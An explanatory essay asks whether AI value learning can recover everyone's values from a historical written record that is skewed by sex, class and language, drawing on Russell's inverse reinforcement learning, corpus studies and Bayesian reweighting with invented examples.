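# Whether an AI System Can Learn Human Values from Biased Human Writing

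## The proposal to learn values from text, and who wrote the text

In value learning, an AI system infers what people want or think is right from evidence, instead of receiving a fixed goal from its designers. Writing is an obvious source of evidence. People have recorded what they wished for and what they condemned in letters, laws, sermons and novels, and a computer can read far more of this than any person could. But most people who ever lived left no surviving writing, and those who did were disproportionately men with money and schooling. This raises the question of whether a machine can learn everyone's values from their writing.

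Two characters discuss this difficulty in Jane Austen's *Persuasion*, published in December 1817. In chapter 23 (Project Gutenberg text), Anne Elliot and a naval officer, Captain Harville, disagree about whether men or women love longer. Harville tells her that "all histories are against you". He says that with a better memory he could give fifty quotations on his side, and he thinks every book he has ever opened says something about woman's inconstancy. He adds that perhaps she will answer that men wrote them all. Anne replies that they did, that men have had far more education, and that "the pen has been in their hands", so she will not accept books as proof. When he asks how they are to prove anything, she answers that they never will. She says each of them probably begins with a little bias towards their own sex and builds on it every favourable case they know. The most striking of those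 cases, she adds, may be ones that nobody can repeat without betraying a confidence.

Anne objects that men wrote most of the books, and that some of the most important evidence is never written down. The second objection would hold even if women had written half of all books. A machine that learns values from text is in Harville's position because it also relies on what people have written, though it can recall far more quotations than he can.

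### Russell's proposal

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed one of the best-known forms of value learning. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) starts from what he calls the standard model of AI, in which designers specify an objective and the machine pursues it. He argues that outside the laboratory, people have very little chance of specifying their objectives completely and correctly, and that a capable machine with a wrong objective may act to stop anyone from interfering. His book *Human Compatible* (2019) replaces the standard model with three principles, quoted in Rohin Shah's summary for his Alignment Newsletter: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. The uncertainty is there for safety, because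 a machine that is unsure what people want has a reason to ask before acting and to let a person switch it off, since the person may know something about the objective that the machine does not.

Russell takes "behaviour" broadly, counting choices, commands, inaction, social structures and artifacts as evidence, which would include books. In an 80,000 Hours interview, *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, he says that people learn about other people from novels by following the characters' choices and sometimes seeing their motives. A machine could use such material to build a general prior about human preferences, meaning the probabilities it gives to hypotheses before it sees the evidence. It would then refine this prior through contact with an individual. For example, it might learn that someone is a vegan and then that the same person voted for Donald Trump, try to reconcile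 the two facts, and gradually build a model of that person.

The technique behind this is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies rewards and the machine works out behaviour that earns them. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour and infers which rewards would explain it. In the interview, Russell gives the example of a person who presses some buttons on a cash machine and takes the money. An observer sees at once that the person wants cash. If the person then steps back and repeats the process, the observer begins to wonder whether there is a withdrawal limit. If somebody is filming, the observer concludes that the person is an actor in a scene.

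Bayesian updating puts numbers on such changes of mind. The learner takes the odds that it gave two hypotheses beforehand and multiplies them by the ratio of the probabilities that the hypotheses assign to the new evidence:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence | A) / P(evidence | B)

Harville's quotations will serve as an example, with invented numbers. Let hypothesis A be that women prize lasting attachment less than men do, and B that the two sexes prize it equally, and let the learner start at even odds. Suppose it assumes that a book will contain a remark on women's fickleness with probability 0.8 if A is true and 0.4 if B is true. Each such book then doubles the odds on A. Ten books bring them to 1,024 to 1, and fifty to more than a thousand million million to 1. Now suppose instead that male authors would make the remark with probability 0.8 whichever hypothesis were true. Each book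 multiplies the odds by one, and after fifty books the learner is exactly where it began. Anne's refusal to let books prove anything amounts to this second assumption. The rule of updating is the same in both cases, and so are the books. Everything turns on what the learner assumes about how the books came to be written. (Even on the first assumption fifty doublings are too many, because songs and proverbs repeat one another and are not fifty separate observations.)

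Text fits only part of Russell's scheme. In his formal model, the assistance game, a human who knows the reward interacts with a robot that must maximise it without knowing it. The human can teach, and the robot can interpret the human's actions as teaching. In plain inverse reinforcement learning, by contrast, the person behaves as if nobody were watching. Learning from text is similarly one-sided, since a machine reading a dead novelist can only observe what she wrote for other readers, and she cannot correct its misreadings. The machine's general prior comes from this one-sided learning, but Russell's proof that a robot in an assistance game leaves people no worse off rests on assumptions about that same prior.

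Russell's book quotes a critic who asked what entitled Western, well-off, white male scientists like him to decide how machines encode human values. In the passage, which Gardels reprints in *Human-Compatible AI*, an article for Noema Magazine, Russell answers that he doesn't want to install any value system. He is talking about preferences in the economist's sense, which cover anything "from pizza to paradise", and he says a machine could in principle keep a separate predictive model for each of the billions of people on Earth.

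This seems right as a reply to the worry about the designer's own values, but it does less to address the worry about who wrote the text. If a billion separate models start from the same prior, they share its errors until evidence about each individual outweighs it. That happens quickly for someone who uses the machine every day, slowly for someone who rarely does, and never for the dead. If the people who rarely use the machine are also those whose ancestors wrote little, the prior will be least accurate for the people whose models depend on it most.

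### Four filters

Four filters stand between what people have valued and what a machine can read: writing, printing, survival and digitisation. A selection model describes how these filters work, from who could write to what then happened to their writing. The evidence for each filter is much better for sex than for class, partly because software can guess an author's sex from a first name but has no comparable clue to income.

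For most of recorded history only a minority could write, and schooling generally reached boys before girls and the well-off before the poor. Even literacy rates, where historians can estimate them, would overstate how many people left a written record, since many who could sign a register or read a prayer book never had the time, paper or occasion to write down what they wanted. Sharoff (2026), in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, adds that elite groups have historically produced texts and controlled their circulation through the standards of publishers, universities and newspapers. Their ways of writing are therefore likely to be over-represented in language models' training data. He acknowledges that web pages come from a broader sample of society, though hand-annotated datasets more often come from elite sources, such as news archives of the 1980s.

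Little is known about this stage, even for a form as well studied as the English novel. According to *Reassembling the English novel, 1789-1919* (2018), literary historians are mostly ignorant of how the make-up of the profession changed over the nineteenth century, except in its first three decades, which an exhaustive bibliography covers. The sociologist Gaye Tuchman found in the archives of the publisher Macmillan that the share of fiction manuscripts submitted by men rose between 1870 and 1917. Her sample is sparse, and Macmillan did not specialise in fiction. Still, the shift at this firm appeared in submissions, before editors chose what to print.

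Underwood, Bamman and Lee (2018), in *The Transformation of Gender in English-Language Fiction*, examined 104,000 works of fiction, mostly from HathiTrust, a digital library drawn largely from academic libraries. Women wrote roughly half of the titles in 1850 and roughly a quarter in 1950. The researchers had doubts about this result because libraries choose what they buy and an algorithm had assigned each author's sex by name, so they drew a second sample by hand, for four separate years, from the lists of new books in Publishers Weekly. The decline in that sample was, if anything, steeper.

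They find two explanations plausible: men moved into novel-writing as it gained status, and other careers opened to women. Women's share of all other books, mostly nonfiction, grew enormously over the longer period, with a pause in the middle of the twentieth century. A learner that trusted later texts more, on the assumption that the written record becomes steadily more representative over time, would be wrong about fiction between 1850 and 1950.

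The same check gives some indication of how much writing survives. HathiTrust holds only 56% of the works of fiction that Underwood and colleagues sampled from Publishers Weekly. The missing works include books that no library kept and books that a library kept but nobody scanned. Cheap formats are less well covered, and Underwood and colleagues name pulp magazines as a known gap. The sample includes only titles that had found a publisher, so it leaves out unpublished letters, diaries and account books.

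A machine that learns from old books may read many women or few, depending on who assembled the collection, as two samples of books in English show. *From Gentlemen to Frontiermen* (2026) uses 150 canonical British and American novels from 1771 to 1930, taken from the literary scholar Andrew Piper's dataset. Women wrote 69 of them, or 46%. *Robust Quantification of Gender Disparity in Pre-Modern English Literature* (Nagaraj and Kejriwal, 2022) began with 3,036 books from Project Gutenberg, dating from 1700 to 1950, and 14 of their 142 authors, about 10%, were women. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because one counts novels and the other counts authors, and the Gutenberg books at this stage still included works other than fiction, but the gap is large.

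Digitisation can also distort a collection over time. *Characterizing the Google Books corpus* (2015), whose subtitle refers to "strong limits" to inferences about social and cultural change, compared the full English data with the fiction alone. Technical terms are frequent in the full data and become more so through the 1980s, while in fiction they are far rarer and, except for "computer", fairly stable. Someone who treated the full data as a record of how English speakers in general think could easily mistake a growing number of technical books for a change in the culture.

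Language narrows the set of writers most. *ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trained language models on 38 gigabytes of text from the years 1221 to 2022 to represent the people of each century. English accounts for 99.94% of the documents. That figure exaggerates the imbalance among the books, because about 1.75 million of the roughly 1.83 million documents are legal texts, all in English. But the Project Gutenberg part is also nearly 90% English, with French next at 2.5%, and the Internet Archive part is almost 95% English. For most of those eight centuries, the great majority of people knew no English.

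The filters affect who gets described as well as whose writing survives. Underwood and colleagues found that in books by men, on average between a quarter and a third of the words describing characters are about women, while in books by women the split is much closer to equal. This gap between male and female authors barely changed in two hundred years. Nagaraj and Kejriwal counted named characters in 2,426 works of fiction from 1800 to 1950 and found medians of 22 men and 6 women per book. Male authors averaged 32 men and 8 women, and female authors averaged 38 men and 21 women.

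The two studies differ on change over time. In the Gutenberg books the male share stays between 75% and 80%, whereas in the larger collection the space given to women shrinks from the middle of the nineteenth century to about 1960, even in books by women. The larger collection deserves more weight here because Nagaraj and Kejriwal had no publication dates and assigned every book to its author's most productive year. Their pronoun counts are also inconsistent, with 74% male pronouns overall but 64% in books by men and 54% in books by women. Both studies rely on software that recognises characters by name. Underwood and colleagues give the example of a servant who appears only as "the footman" and so is not counted. Leaving out such characters loses a good part of what fiction shows about class.

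### Skew, prejudice and systematic error

People use the word "bias" for at least three faults in a text, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others. Skew is a mismatch between the people represented in the text and the people who lived. Prejudice is hostile or demeaning content, whoever wrote it. Systematic error is a regular fault in human reasoning or choice, which psychologists call a cognitive bias. The conversation in *Persuasion* contains all three. Men wrote Harville's books, which is skew. The jibes at women's fickleness in those books are prejudice. The habit of collecting cases that favour one's own side, which Anne attributes to both sexes, is a systematic error.

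Prejudice is the easiest of the three to search for because it is explicit in the text. Writing can be skewed even when no single sentence is objectionable. When Nagaraj and Kejriwal grouped the adjectives that surround a character's first appearance, the groups for men contained words such as "strongest" and "sensible", and those for women "beautiful", "gentle" and "frightened". They call this part of their work qualitative and say it needs further experiments. A filter that removed every insult from the library would not remove these adjectives.

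Systematic error is another kind of problem, because even perfectly representative text would contain it. Russell gives the example of a chess player who blunders and loses. A machine that watched the game and assumed the player was perfectly rational might conclude that the player preferred to lose. To avoid this, he argues, the machine needs an account of how human minds actually work. Similarly, if nearly everyone misjudges some kind of risk, a library with equal contributions from every person would still contain the misjudgement, and a naive reader would mistake it for a preference.

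A further distinction is whether text is the learner's target or its evidence. The target is what the learner has to get right to score well, and evidence is what it uses to do so. In basic training, a language model has to predict the next word or a missing one, so text is its target. For example, *Crossing the Gender Binary* (2026) hid gendered words in sentences from science fiction and general fiction and examined what a language model predicted in their place. The model replaced a feminine word with a masculine one at nearly the same rate in both, 17.2% in science fiction and 16.8% in general fiction. Where a science-fiction story reversed the usual roles, for instance by putting women in charge of cities, the model still strongly preferred the masculine term.

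This is a reasonable prediction about English prose, which rarely shows women running cities, and the result could arise without a single hostile sentence in the training data. But it would be badly wrong as a conclusion about what women can do or would like to do. Russell's learner is meant to learn what people prefer, so it treats the same novels only as evidence, which it may discount or even read against the author's intention. The four main positions on learning values from a skewed record disagree in large part about whether machines that begin by predicting text can come to treat it as evidence in this way.

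One view is that a machine that learns from skewed text will end up with skewed values, because its training rewards it for matching the text. Others hold that a sufficiently capable learner can correct for the skew by reasoning about who wrote the text, for whom and why, as a historian does with a one-sided archive. A more pessimistic view is that such reasoning cannot show what people who left no writing wanted, because very different accounts of their wishes fit the surviving text equally well. The last view is that living people must be asked, and that the written record can at most help decide what to ask them.

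## The view that skewed text produces skewed values

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) makes the best-known case for this view. Developers were then training language models on ever larger collections of text, from 16 gigabytes for BERT in 2019 to 745 gigabytes for Switch-C in 2021. The paper argues that size does not guarantee diversity, because each stage of collection favours people who hold their society's dominant views. Internet users are disproportionately young and from developed countries, the method of crawling the web determines which of their discussions are collected, and filters then remove some of those. The paper concludes that in British and American English, misogynistic, ageist and white supremacist views are more common in the training data than in the population. On this account, adding more text from the same source does not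 help, because a larger sample reduces random error but leaves the proportions unchanged.

Bender and colleagues also hold that language models manipulate the form of language without understanding it. Such a model could not discount a text because of who wrote it, so people have to correct the skew. They should choose and document the training text, and collect no more than they can document. Sharoff regards the "stochastic parrots" label as underclaiming, since it emphasizes the limits of current systems and leaves out how they improve. But skewed text could produce skewed values even if models did understand language, because a model that understood its authors perfectly would still score best in training by predicting what they wrote.

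Johnson, Panai and colleagues extend the argument to whole cultures in *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (2022). They hypothesise that if a model's training data reflect one culture more than others, that culture's mainstream values will influence the text it generates. Their example is OpenAI's GPT-3, announced in 2020. English made up over 93% of its training data but is the first language of about 5% of people. *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same seven researchers, counts 181 billion English words in those data and 190 million Chinese ones. According to the 2022 preprint, even the entire internet in every language would leave out large parts of humanity. The preprint puts internet use in Africa at 37% of men and 20% of women.

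Developers could in principle correct a model's values after it has learned to predict text, but *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that they will. Smart and colleagues read 94 papers on value alignment, chosen from the most cited work of 2016 to 2024. Most of the papers used preferences as a stand-in for human values, which they did not define, and Smart and colleagues complain that the field hardly addresses whose values it means. They do not argue that skewed text produces skewed values. But if nobody decides whose values a model should have, the attitudes that its training text made most likely will tend to remain.

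### How a frequent attitude becomes a default

Training scores a language model on each word it predicts. The usual penalty, in bits, is

penalty = −log₂ P(next word | preceding words)

so the model pays little when it gave the actual next word a high probability, and a lot when it gave it a low one. An invented example shows what follows. Suppose a collection holds 1,000 passages in which an author begins "A wife ought to" and continues with either "obey" or "choose". Men wrote 900 of them and women 100. Men write "obey" 80% of the time and women 30% of the time, which makes 720 plus 30, or 750 passages in all.

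A model that cannot tell the authors apart gets its lowest average penalty, 0.81 bits per passage, by giving "obey" a probability of 75%. If women had written half of the passages, the best probability would have been 55%. But a model that used 55% on the actual collection, to be fair to the women who did not write, would get a higher average penalty, 0.93 bits. At 75%, the penalty is 0.4 bits for each "obey", the more common attitude, and 2 bits for each "choose".

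Training on such passages adjusts numbers the model uses for all text, so a pattern in opinions about wives can also affect sentences that express no opinion. Researchers first measured this effect in word vectors, which predate today's language models. A word vector is a list of numbers for one word, computed so that words used in similar surroundings get similar lists. As *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) recounts, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2016) found that popular word vectors relate "man" to "computer programmer" much as they relate "woman" to "homemaker".

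Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) proposed a general measure. It starts from two lists of attribute words, for example words about careers and words about family life, and computes for any other word w

association of w = average closeness of w to list A − average closeness of w to list B

where closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Comparing the result for men's names with the result for women's names shows whether one group lies nearer to careers. They also tested whether a score could be an accident of which words they had picked. *Considerations for the Interpretation of Bias Measures of Word Embeddings* (2019) quotes their conclusion that "text corpora contain recoverable and accurate imprints of our historic biases".

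Associations of this kind are a rough guide to attitudes. Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books*, computed word vectors from bestselling novels of the 1950s and found "murderer" closer to words for women than to words for men, by almost as much as "homemaker" was. Yet language models tuned on bestsellers supplied a man in 58% to 85% of responses when completing a sentence about catching a murderer, depending on the model. Word vectors reflect which words appear near each other, regardless of what the author meant, so one likely reason for the association with women is that crime novels mention murderers and their female victims together.

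The next step concerns who is speaking. A model's prediction can be written as a sum over the possible authors of a passage:

P(next words | context) = Σ P(author | context) × P(next words | author, context)

If the context gives no clue to the author, each group's weight equals its share of the text. In the example, this gives the earlier figure of 75% (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3). An unmarked speaker therefore sounds mostly like the most common kind of author, which is also the kind people are least likely to label. While compiling a database of writers for *The Literary Canons of Large-Language Models*, Toro Isaza and Kopp (2025) noticed that biographies and interviews often do not mention race when an author is white but typically do for other authors. For a model trained on such text, a missing label would be evidence that the author belongs to the majority.

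A model's output can be more skewed than the text it was trained on. Many systems have a setting called temperature, T, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results. At a temperature of 0.3, odds of 3 to 1 on "obey" become about 39 to 1. "Choose" appears in 25% of the invented passages, 10% of which were written by women, but it would appear in only about 2.5% of the output. Sharoff calls the tendency to favour common patterns frequency bias and argues that it amplifies the skew in the data, though he illustrates the effect without measuring it. Johnson and colleagues warn of a feedback loop, in which people publish the output, developers train new models on it, and the loss carries over into the next collection of text.

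### GPT-3's summaries of other people's values

The researchers behind the two GPT-3 papers tested their hypothesis between June and October 2021, on an early version that OpenAI had modified very little after its basic training. They chose laws, speeches and philosophical works with clear values, many of them at odds with majority opinion in the United States, and had GPT-3 summarise each one. They used two templates supplied by OpenAI, headed "TL;DR" and "Summarize for a second grader". English texts got six runs and most others more. The team then discussed whether each summary had kept the values of the original. In 2025 they went back to the raw data, and the 2026 paper gives these counts:

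| Text | Runs | Summaries that kept its values |
|---|---|---|
| Australian firearms law, 1996 | 6 | 4 |
| Simone de Beauvoir, *The Second Sex* | 9 | 3 |
| Angela Merkel on refugees, 2015 | 20 | 6 |
| French government text on secularism | 12 | 1 |
| UN convention on discrimination against women | 8 | 7 |

The firearms law makes owning a gun a privilege conditional on public safety, but one summary described it as a first step towards confiscating all firearms and ending the right to self-defence, and urged Australians to ask their representatives to vote against it. De Beauvoir's passage criticises men who want a woman to resist for a while before she submits, but one summary said that women find nice men boring and prefer dangerous ones. Summaries of the French text repeatedly presented secularism as a defence against Islam.

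These results show that an early model could replace a text's values with more familiar ones, but they are weak evidence about how often this happened or why. Johnson and colleagues call their examples illustrative and not statistically representative. They chose the texts and judged the summaries themselves, and some of the judgements are debatable. They count a UNESCO text on the environmental duties of people who build and use AI as stable, although several of the summaries they print are mainly about how AI can help conservation. For Merkel's speech, they count six faithful summaries, ten altered and five incoherent, which adds up to 21 although there were only 20 runs. The two papers also report different results for the UN convention. According to the 2022 preprint, the summaries leaned towards opposing abortion, whereas the 2026 paper reports that seven of eight kept the convention's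 position on reproductive choice.

If the later count is right, it is hard to reconcile with the hypothesis. Johnson and colleagues cite a survey in which 61.8% of Americans chose the half of the scale for seeing abortion as less justified, so a simple pull towards majority American opinion should have altered this text too. They suggest that texts negotiated by many countries reflect the values of several traditions, or that treaty language leaves less room for reinterpretation.

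The results for a speech by Malcolm X do not fit a simple bias toward American values either. He was American, but the preprint reports that the summaries kept none of his values and repeatedly called the Democrats the party of the Ku Klux Klan. This result is closer to the claim of Bender and colleagues, which concerns dominant views within a society as well as between societies.

### Models tuned on one decade's novels

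A better test would keep the model the same and change only the text. Madhusudan and colleagues came close to this. They sorted 593 popular novels, mostly from American bestseller lists, by decade from the 1950s to the 2010s. They then took three language models already trained on large general collections of text and further trained seven versions of each, one on each decade's novels. Every version completed sentences such as "The CEO of the company I am interviewing for is" 50 times each, and GPT-4 classified the answers.

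With Llama 3, the 1950s version made the chief executive a woman in 8% of responses and the 2010s version in 22%. The share of men fell from 60% to 42%, and the remaining responses left the executive's gender unclear. Answers in which a woman's partner was also a woman rose from 2% to 12%. Every version started from the same model, so the differences presumably come from the books. However, there were only 50 responses per version, so the number of women executives rose only from four to eleven.

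Other results fit less well with the idea that the versions mirror their decades. Black mathematicians fell from 28% of responses in the 1950s version to 6% in the 2010s version. Madhusudan and colleagues relate this to the continuing scarcity of Black scientists in contemporary fiction. That might explain the low figure for the 2010s, but it is hard to believe that bestsellers of the 1950s had more Black mathematicians in them. The researchers' word-vector method gave no result for "CEO" in the 1950s because the term did not occur in the novels. The 1950s version's responses about chief executives must have come from how the novels portray men and women in general, combined with what the model had already learned elsewhere. They conclude that the books and not the original training drive the results, partly because the three models end up with similar answers. All three make the nurse a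 woman in roughly 70% of responses, but they could easily have learned that from their original training text.

### The reply from conditional prediction

The main reply is that a text predictor learns what each kind of author tends to write in each kind of context, rather than learning one average author, because this improves its score. In the invented example, a model that ignored the author had an average loss of 0.81 bits per passage. A model that picked up clues to the author's sex, and gave "obey" a probability of 80% for men and 30% for women, would have an average loss of only 0.74 bits. So the scoring that seemed to entrench the majority view also rewards the model for learning how the minority differs. The skew in the collection affects how much weight the model gives each kind of author when the context contains no clues, but a few words of context can change that weight. If the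 passage opens as a letter from a woman to her sister, the probability of "obey" should fall towards 30%. If this reply is right, skewed text does not by itself determine what a model favours, and much depends on the prompt and any later training.

Sharoff describes an experiment at Anthropic that provides similar evidence. The researchers had a language model write first-person biographies of a conservative and a liberal, then gave each biography back to a model and asked whether it would prefer a smaller or a bigger government. The answers matched the politics of the biography. Sharoff discusses this as sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user, and attributes it partly to training on human ratings, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of prediction. But he also attributes it partly to the tendency of the parts of a coherent text to agree with one another, which is what we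 would expect if the reply is right.

The prompt may also explain the GPT-3 summaries. "TL;DR" stands for "too long; didn't read", and people put it above short summaries on web forums. An early model given a gun law followed by this label may have continued as a forum user would, and American forum users often discuss gun laws. A treaty could instead have led the model to produce official prose, in which women's rights are a routine subject. If so, the same model with the same skewed training might have summarised the firearms law quite faithfully under a heading written by an Australian civil servant, but the researchers did not test this.

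Defaults are a problem even if the reply is correct, because most people who use a model do not specify whose views they want. Toro Isaza and Kopp prompted four models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, to name or recommend books, and collected 30,302 title-author pairs. All four models named *Pride and Prejudice* most often, women wrote four of the ten most frequent titles, and the overall preference for male authors was slight. But the great majority of the authors were Western, and even when the prompt asked for the "global literary canon", authors from outside the West made up only 15%. These lists do not directly measure a model's own preferences, since a canon partly reflects what critics admire. They do show that a change of context may shift the default much less than the prompt's wording would suggest. A value learner that asked such a model what people want, without specifying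 which people, would probably get an answer weighted towards those who wrote the most.

The reply also assumes that the model has enough text from each kind of author. In the example, treating women as if they wrote like men costs an extra 0.84 bits on each passage by a woman. If 100 of every 1,000 passages are by women, the mistake adds 0.08 bits to the average penalty, which is a clear signal for training to correct it. If only one is, the mistake adds less than 0.001 bits, and a single passage, which contains either "obey" or "choose", is too little to estimate a rate of 30% anyway. The model's estimate then has to come from other authors who seem similar, or from what outsiders wrote about the group. If a servant left no writing and appears in his employers' novels only as "the footman", an answer in his name would rest entirely on what other people wrote.

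## The view that a learner can correct for the skew by reasoning

A historian can test an employer's account of his footman by asking how much the employer knew of the man's life, what he had reason to hide, and what he revealed unintentionally while writing about something else. On this view, a capable machine could read the whole written record in the same way, and so learn the values of many people who wrote very little of it.

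The argument has three premises. First, a text is evidence produced by a selective process: somebody had a reason to write it, and it was then printed, survived and was digitised when other texts were not. Second, a learner can model that process. Third, a learner trying to find out what everyone values becomes more accurate when it gives less weight to writers who represent only a few people. If all three are true, the learner has a reason to correct for the skew even if nobody tells it to be fair. Much of the argument draws on Russell's work, although applying his scheme to elite authors is an extension of it.

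### Writing as a kind of behaviour

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell notes that people may not be able to articulate their values and needs, so he proposes that machines learn them from behaviour. If writing is a kind of behaviour, then the machine's task, given a sentence about what women want, is to explain why someone wrote it.

Russell applies this idea to requests in the Future of Life Institute's *Human Compatible*, a podcast interview about his book. His late colleague Robert Wilensky built the Unix Consultant, a program that helped people manage their computer files. If a user asked for more disk space, deleting every file would satisfy the literal request, but the user presumably needed most of those files for some larger plan. Russell credits the general point to the philosopher Paul Grice, who noticed that people often do not literally mean what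 they say, so a listener has to consider the context and the speaker's motives. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Russell for 80,000 Hours, adds that a machine should also take into account that a person bothered to say one thing and not another.

Readers can interpret old documents in the same way. In 1740, South Carolina made it an offence to teach enslaved people to write. The statute shows what the legislators wanted, but legislators seldom forbid something that nobody does or wants to do, so it is also evidence that some enslaved people were learning to write, or wanted to. Although the law helped to keep their words out of the written record, a reader can infer from it that some of them valued writing.

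To draw such conclusions, a learner needs a model of how people turn preferences into actions, including how they make mistakes, as the chess player did who blundered without wanting to lose. Russell admits that explaining actions as mistakes can go too far. The chess champion Garry Kasparov could logically have wanted to lose every game and kept winning because he was so bad at choosing moves. Russell rejects this explanation because it would make the word "preference" meaningless. He proposes assuming that people are minimally rational, meaning that they generally make the obvious choice when there is one. Someone who takes a $1,000 bill over a lump of coal prefers the money, and a learner can work from easy cases like this towards harder ones.

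Correcting for the skew is harder with texts because people other than the writers decided which ones to print and keep. When a learner has no good figures for a group, such as servants or farm labourers, it could still consider a range of values for that group's share of the texts, though its answer would be less certain.

### The formula

A learner that works in this way uses an extended version of the updating rule that Harville's quotations illustrated. For any hypothesis V about what people value,

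P(V | texts) ∝ P(V) × P(text 1 | V, g₁, S) × P(text 2 | V, g₂, S) × …

The first term on the right is the prior. Each of the other terms is the probability that a member of group g would write such a text, and that it would reach the machine, if V were true. Here g is the group the text's author belonged to, and S is the selection model. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The learner calculates the right-hand side for every hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Multiplying the terms is valid only if the texts are independent of one another once V, the groups and S are fixed, and books that copy each other are not independent.

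An invented example shows how much the author's group can matter. Group A makes up 10% of the people and writes 95% of the texts, and 80% of its members approve of a certain practice. Group B is everyone else, and only 20% of its members approve. Suppose the learner already knows the figure for A and is comparing two hypotheses about B, that 20% approve and that 80% approve. A text by a member of A is equally probable on both hypotheses, so even 950 such texts leave the odds unchanged. A text in which a member of B objects to the practice has a probability of 0.8 on the first hypothesis and 0.2 on the second, so it multiplies the odds in favor of the first by four. If the odds start even, five such texts raise them to 1,024 to 1.

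On this question the learner ignores 95% of what it has read because those texts carry no information about B. In practice they would carry some, since people in the same society usually have much in common. The learner can allow for this by giving a higher prior probability to hypotheses in which the two groups are alike. If it assumed this too strongly, though, it would be slower to believe B's objections.

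### Counting people instead of texts

Now suppose the learner wants to know how many people approve overall. In a collection of 1,000 texts, 760 members of A and 10 members of B approve, which comes to 77%. The true figure for the population is 26% (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2). Reweighting removes the error by giving each text a weight:

weight = group's share of people / group's share of texts

This comes to about 0.105 for a text from A and 18 for a text from B, so each text from B counts 171 times as much. With these weights the estimate is 26%. (A Bayesian learner would not literally count a text 171 times, which would make it far too confident. It would estimate the rate of approval in each group and combine the two rates according to the size of the groups, which leads to the same figure.)

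A learner has reason to correct for the skew if its target is what people in general approve of, but not if its target is the texts themselves. Under the penalty that developers use to train language models, a learner that has to predict the texts receives an average penalty of 0.78 bits per text if it answers 77% and 1.60 bits if it answers 26%. If it has to predict whether a randomly chosen person approves, the penalty is 1.67 bits for 77% and 0.83 bits for 26%. Nobody can choose people at random from the eighteenth century, so for the dead this second score is a standard for judging the learner's reasoning, not a direct training signal.

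Russell's scheme targets people's actual preferences. In his exchange with Gardels, he describes a simple utilitarian AI that maximises the sum of everyone's utilities. If it took an action that affected only Chinese people, he says, its choice would reflect their values. By the same logic, the relevant figure for an action that affected only group B would be 20%, however much members of group A had written about it. Whether those preferences are the right target is a separate question.

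The correction makes the estimate less precise. Statisticians express the loss as an effective sample size:

effective number of texts = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

For the 1,000 texts this gives about 62, meaning they carry roughly as much information about the population as 62 people chosen at random, because the corrected estimate depends almost entirely on the 50 texts from B. The standard error, which measures how far an estimate typically strays by chance, rises from about 1.3 percentage points to about 5. The raw estimate is 51 points too high. Correcting it gives an estimate that is right on average but could easily fall anywhere between 16% and 36%.

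A machine that can read a very large number of texts can often make up for this loss. About 16,200 texts with the same mix of authors would be as informative as a random sample of 1,000 people. But the loss grows quickly as a group's share of the texts shrinks. If B had written only one text in every 100,000, a million texts would be as informative as a random sample of about 12 people.

Mistakes about who wrote what can do more damage than having only a small number of texts. Samuel Richardson, a prosperous London printer, wrote his novel *Pamela* (1740) largely as the letters of a young maidservant, and a careless learner might take it for a maidservant's testimony. Suppose the learner wrongly assigns 5% of A's texts to B. Those texts would make up nearly half of the texts under B's name. Approval in the texts under B's name would rise from 20% to 49%, and the estimate for the whole population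 would be 52%, twice the true figure. The more weight a learner gives to a group, the more it needs to be right about who belongs to it. It also has to assume that the members of B who wrote were typical of B, which will be false if the opinions in a text affected its chances of survival.

### Evidence that authors gave against themselves

Reweighting needs some texts from each group. When a group has none, a learner can still use what other people wrote if it considers why they wrote it. Historians call this source criticism. They ask who produced a document and for whom, what the author could have known and stood to gain, and whether independent sources agree. The French historian Marc Bloch observed in *The Historian's Craft*, published posthumously in 1949, that historians increasingly relied on "witnesses in spite of themselves", people who left evidence without meaning to inform later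 generations.

Russell gives an informal example in the 80,000 Hours interview. In the eighteenth-century books he reads with his children, people who land on an unexplored island kill the first animal they see. In nineteenth-century books they sometimes do, and by the twentieth century it no longer seems natural. A novelist whose sailors shoot an animal in passing is probably not trying to persuade anyone, so the scene may be better evidence of what readers found normal than an essay on the treatment of animals would be.

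Sometimes this kind of evidence contradicts what the same people set out to argue. Many slaveholders and their supporters in the American South claimed in print that enslaved people were content, but slaveholders also paid newspapers to print notices offering rewards for people who had escaped. In September 1769, Thomas Jefferson advertised in the *Virginia Gazette* for a shoemaker named Sandy, who had left with a white horse and his shoemaking tools. Slaveholders had reason to claim contentment when they wrote essays about slavery, but in a notice they needed to describe the person accurately if they hoped to get him back.

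With invented numbers, the formula shows how far the notices can change a learner's mind. Let it begin with a probability of 50% that the enslaved were content. The essays leave this unchanged if slaveholders would have written them in either case. Now suppose that the probability of finding regular runaway notices in the newspapers is 5% if the enslaved were content and 80% if they were not. Then

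P(content | notices) = (0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.80) ≈ 0.06

The probability of contentment falls to about 6%, even though slaveholders wrote every document the learner used. The calculation treats the regular appearance of notices as a single observation. Repeating the calculation for each notice would be wrong because the notices share causes, although their number helps show how widespread escape was.

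Abolitionists reasoned in much the same way. For *American Slavery As It Is* (1839), Theodore Weld and the sisters Angelina and Sarah Grimké went through thousands of Southern newspapers and reprinted slaveholders' own notices, many of which identified people by their scars or brands. A Southern reader who dismissed an abolitionist's description of a whipping as propaganda would find it harder to dismiss an advertisement that a slaveholder had paid for.

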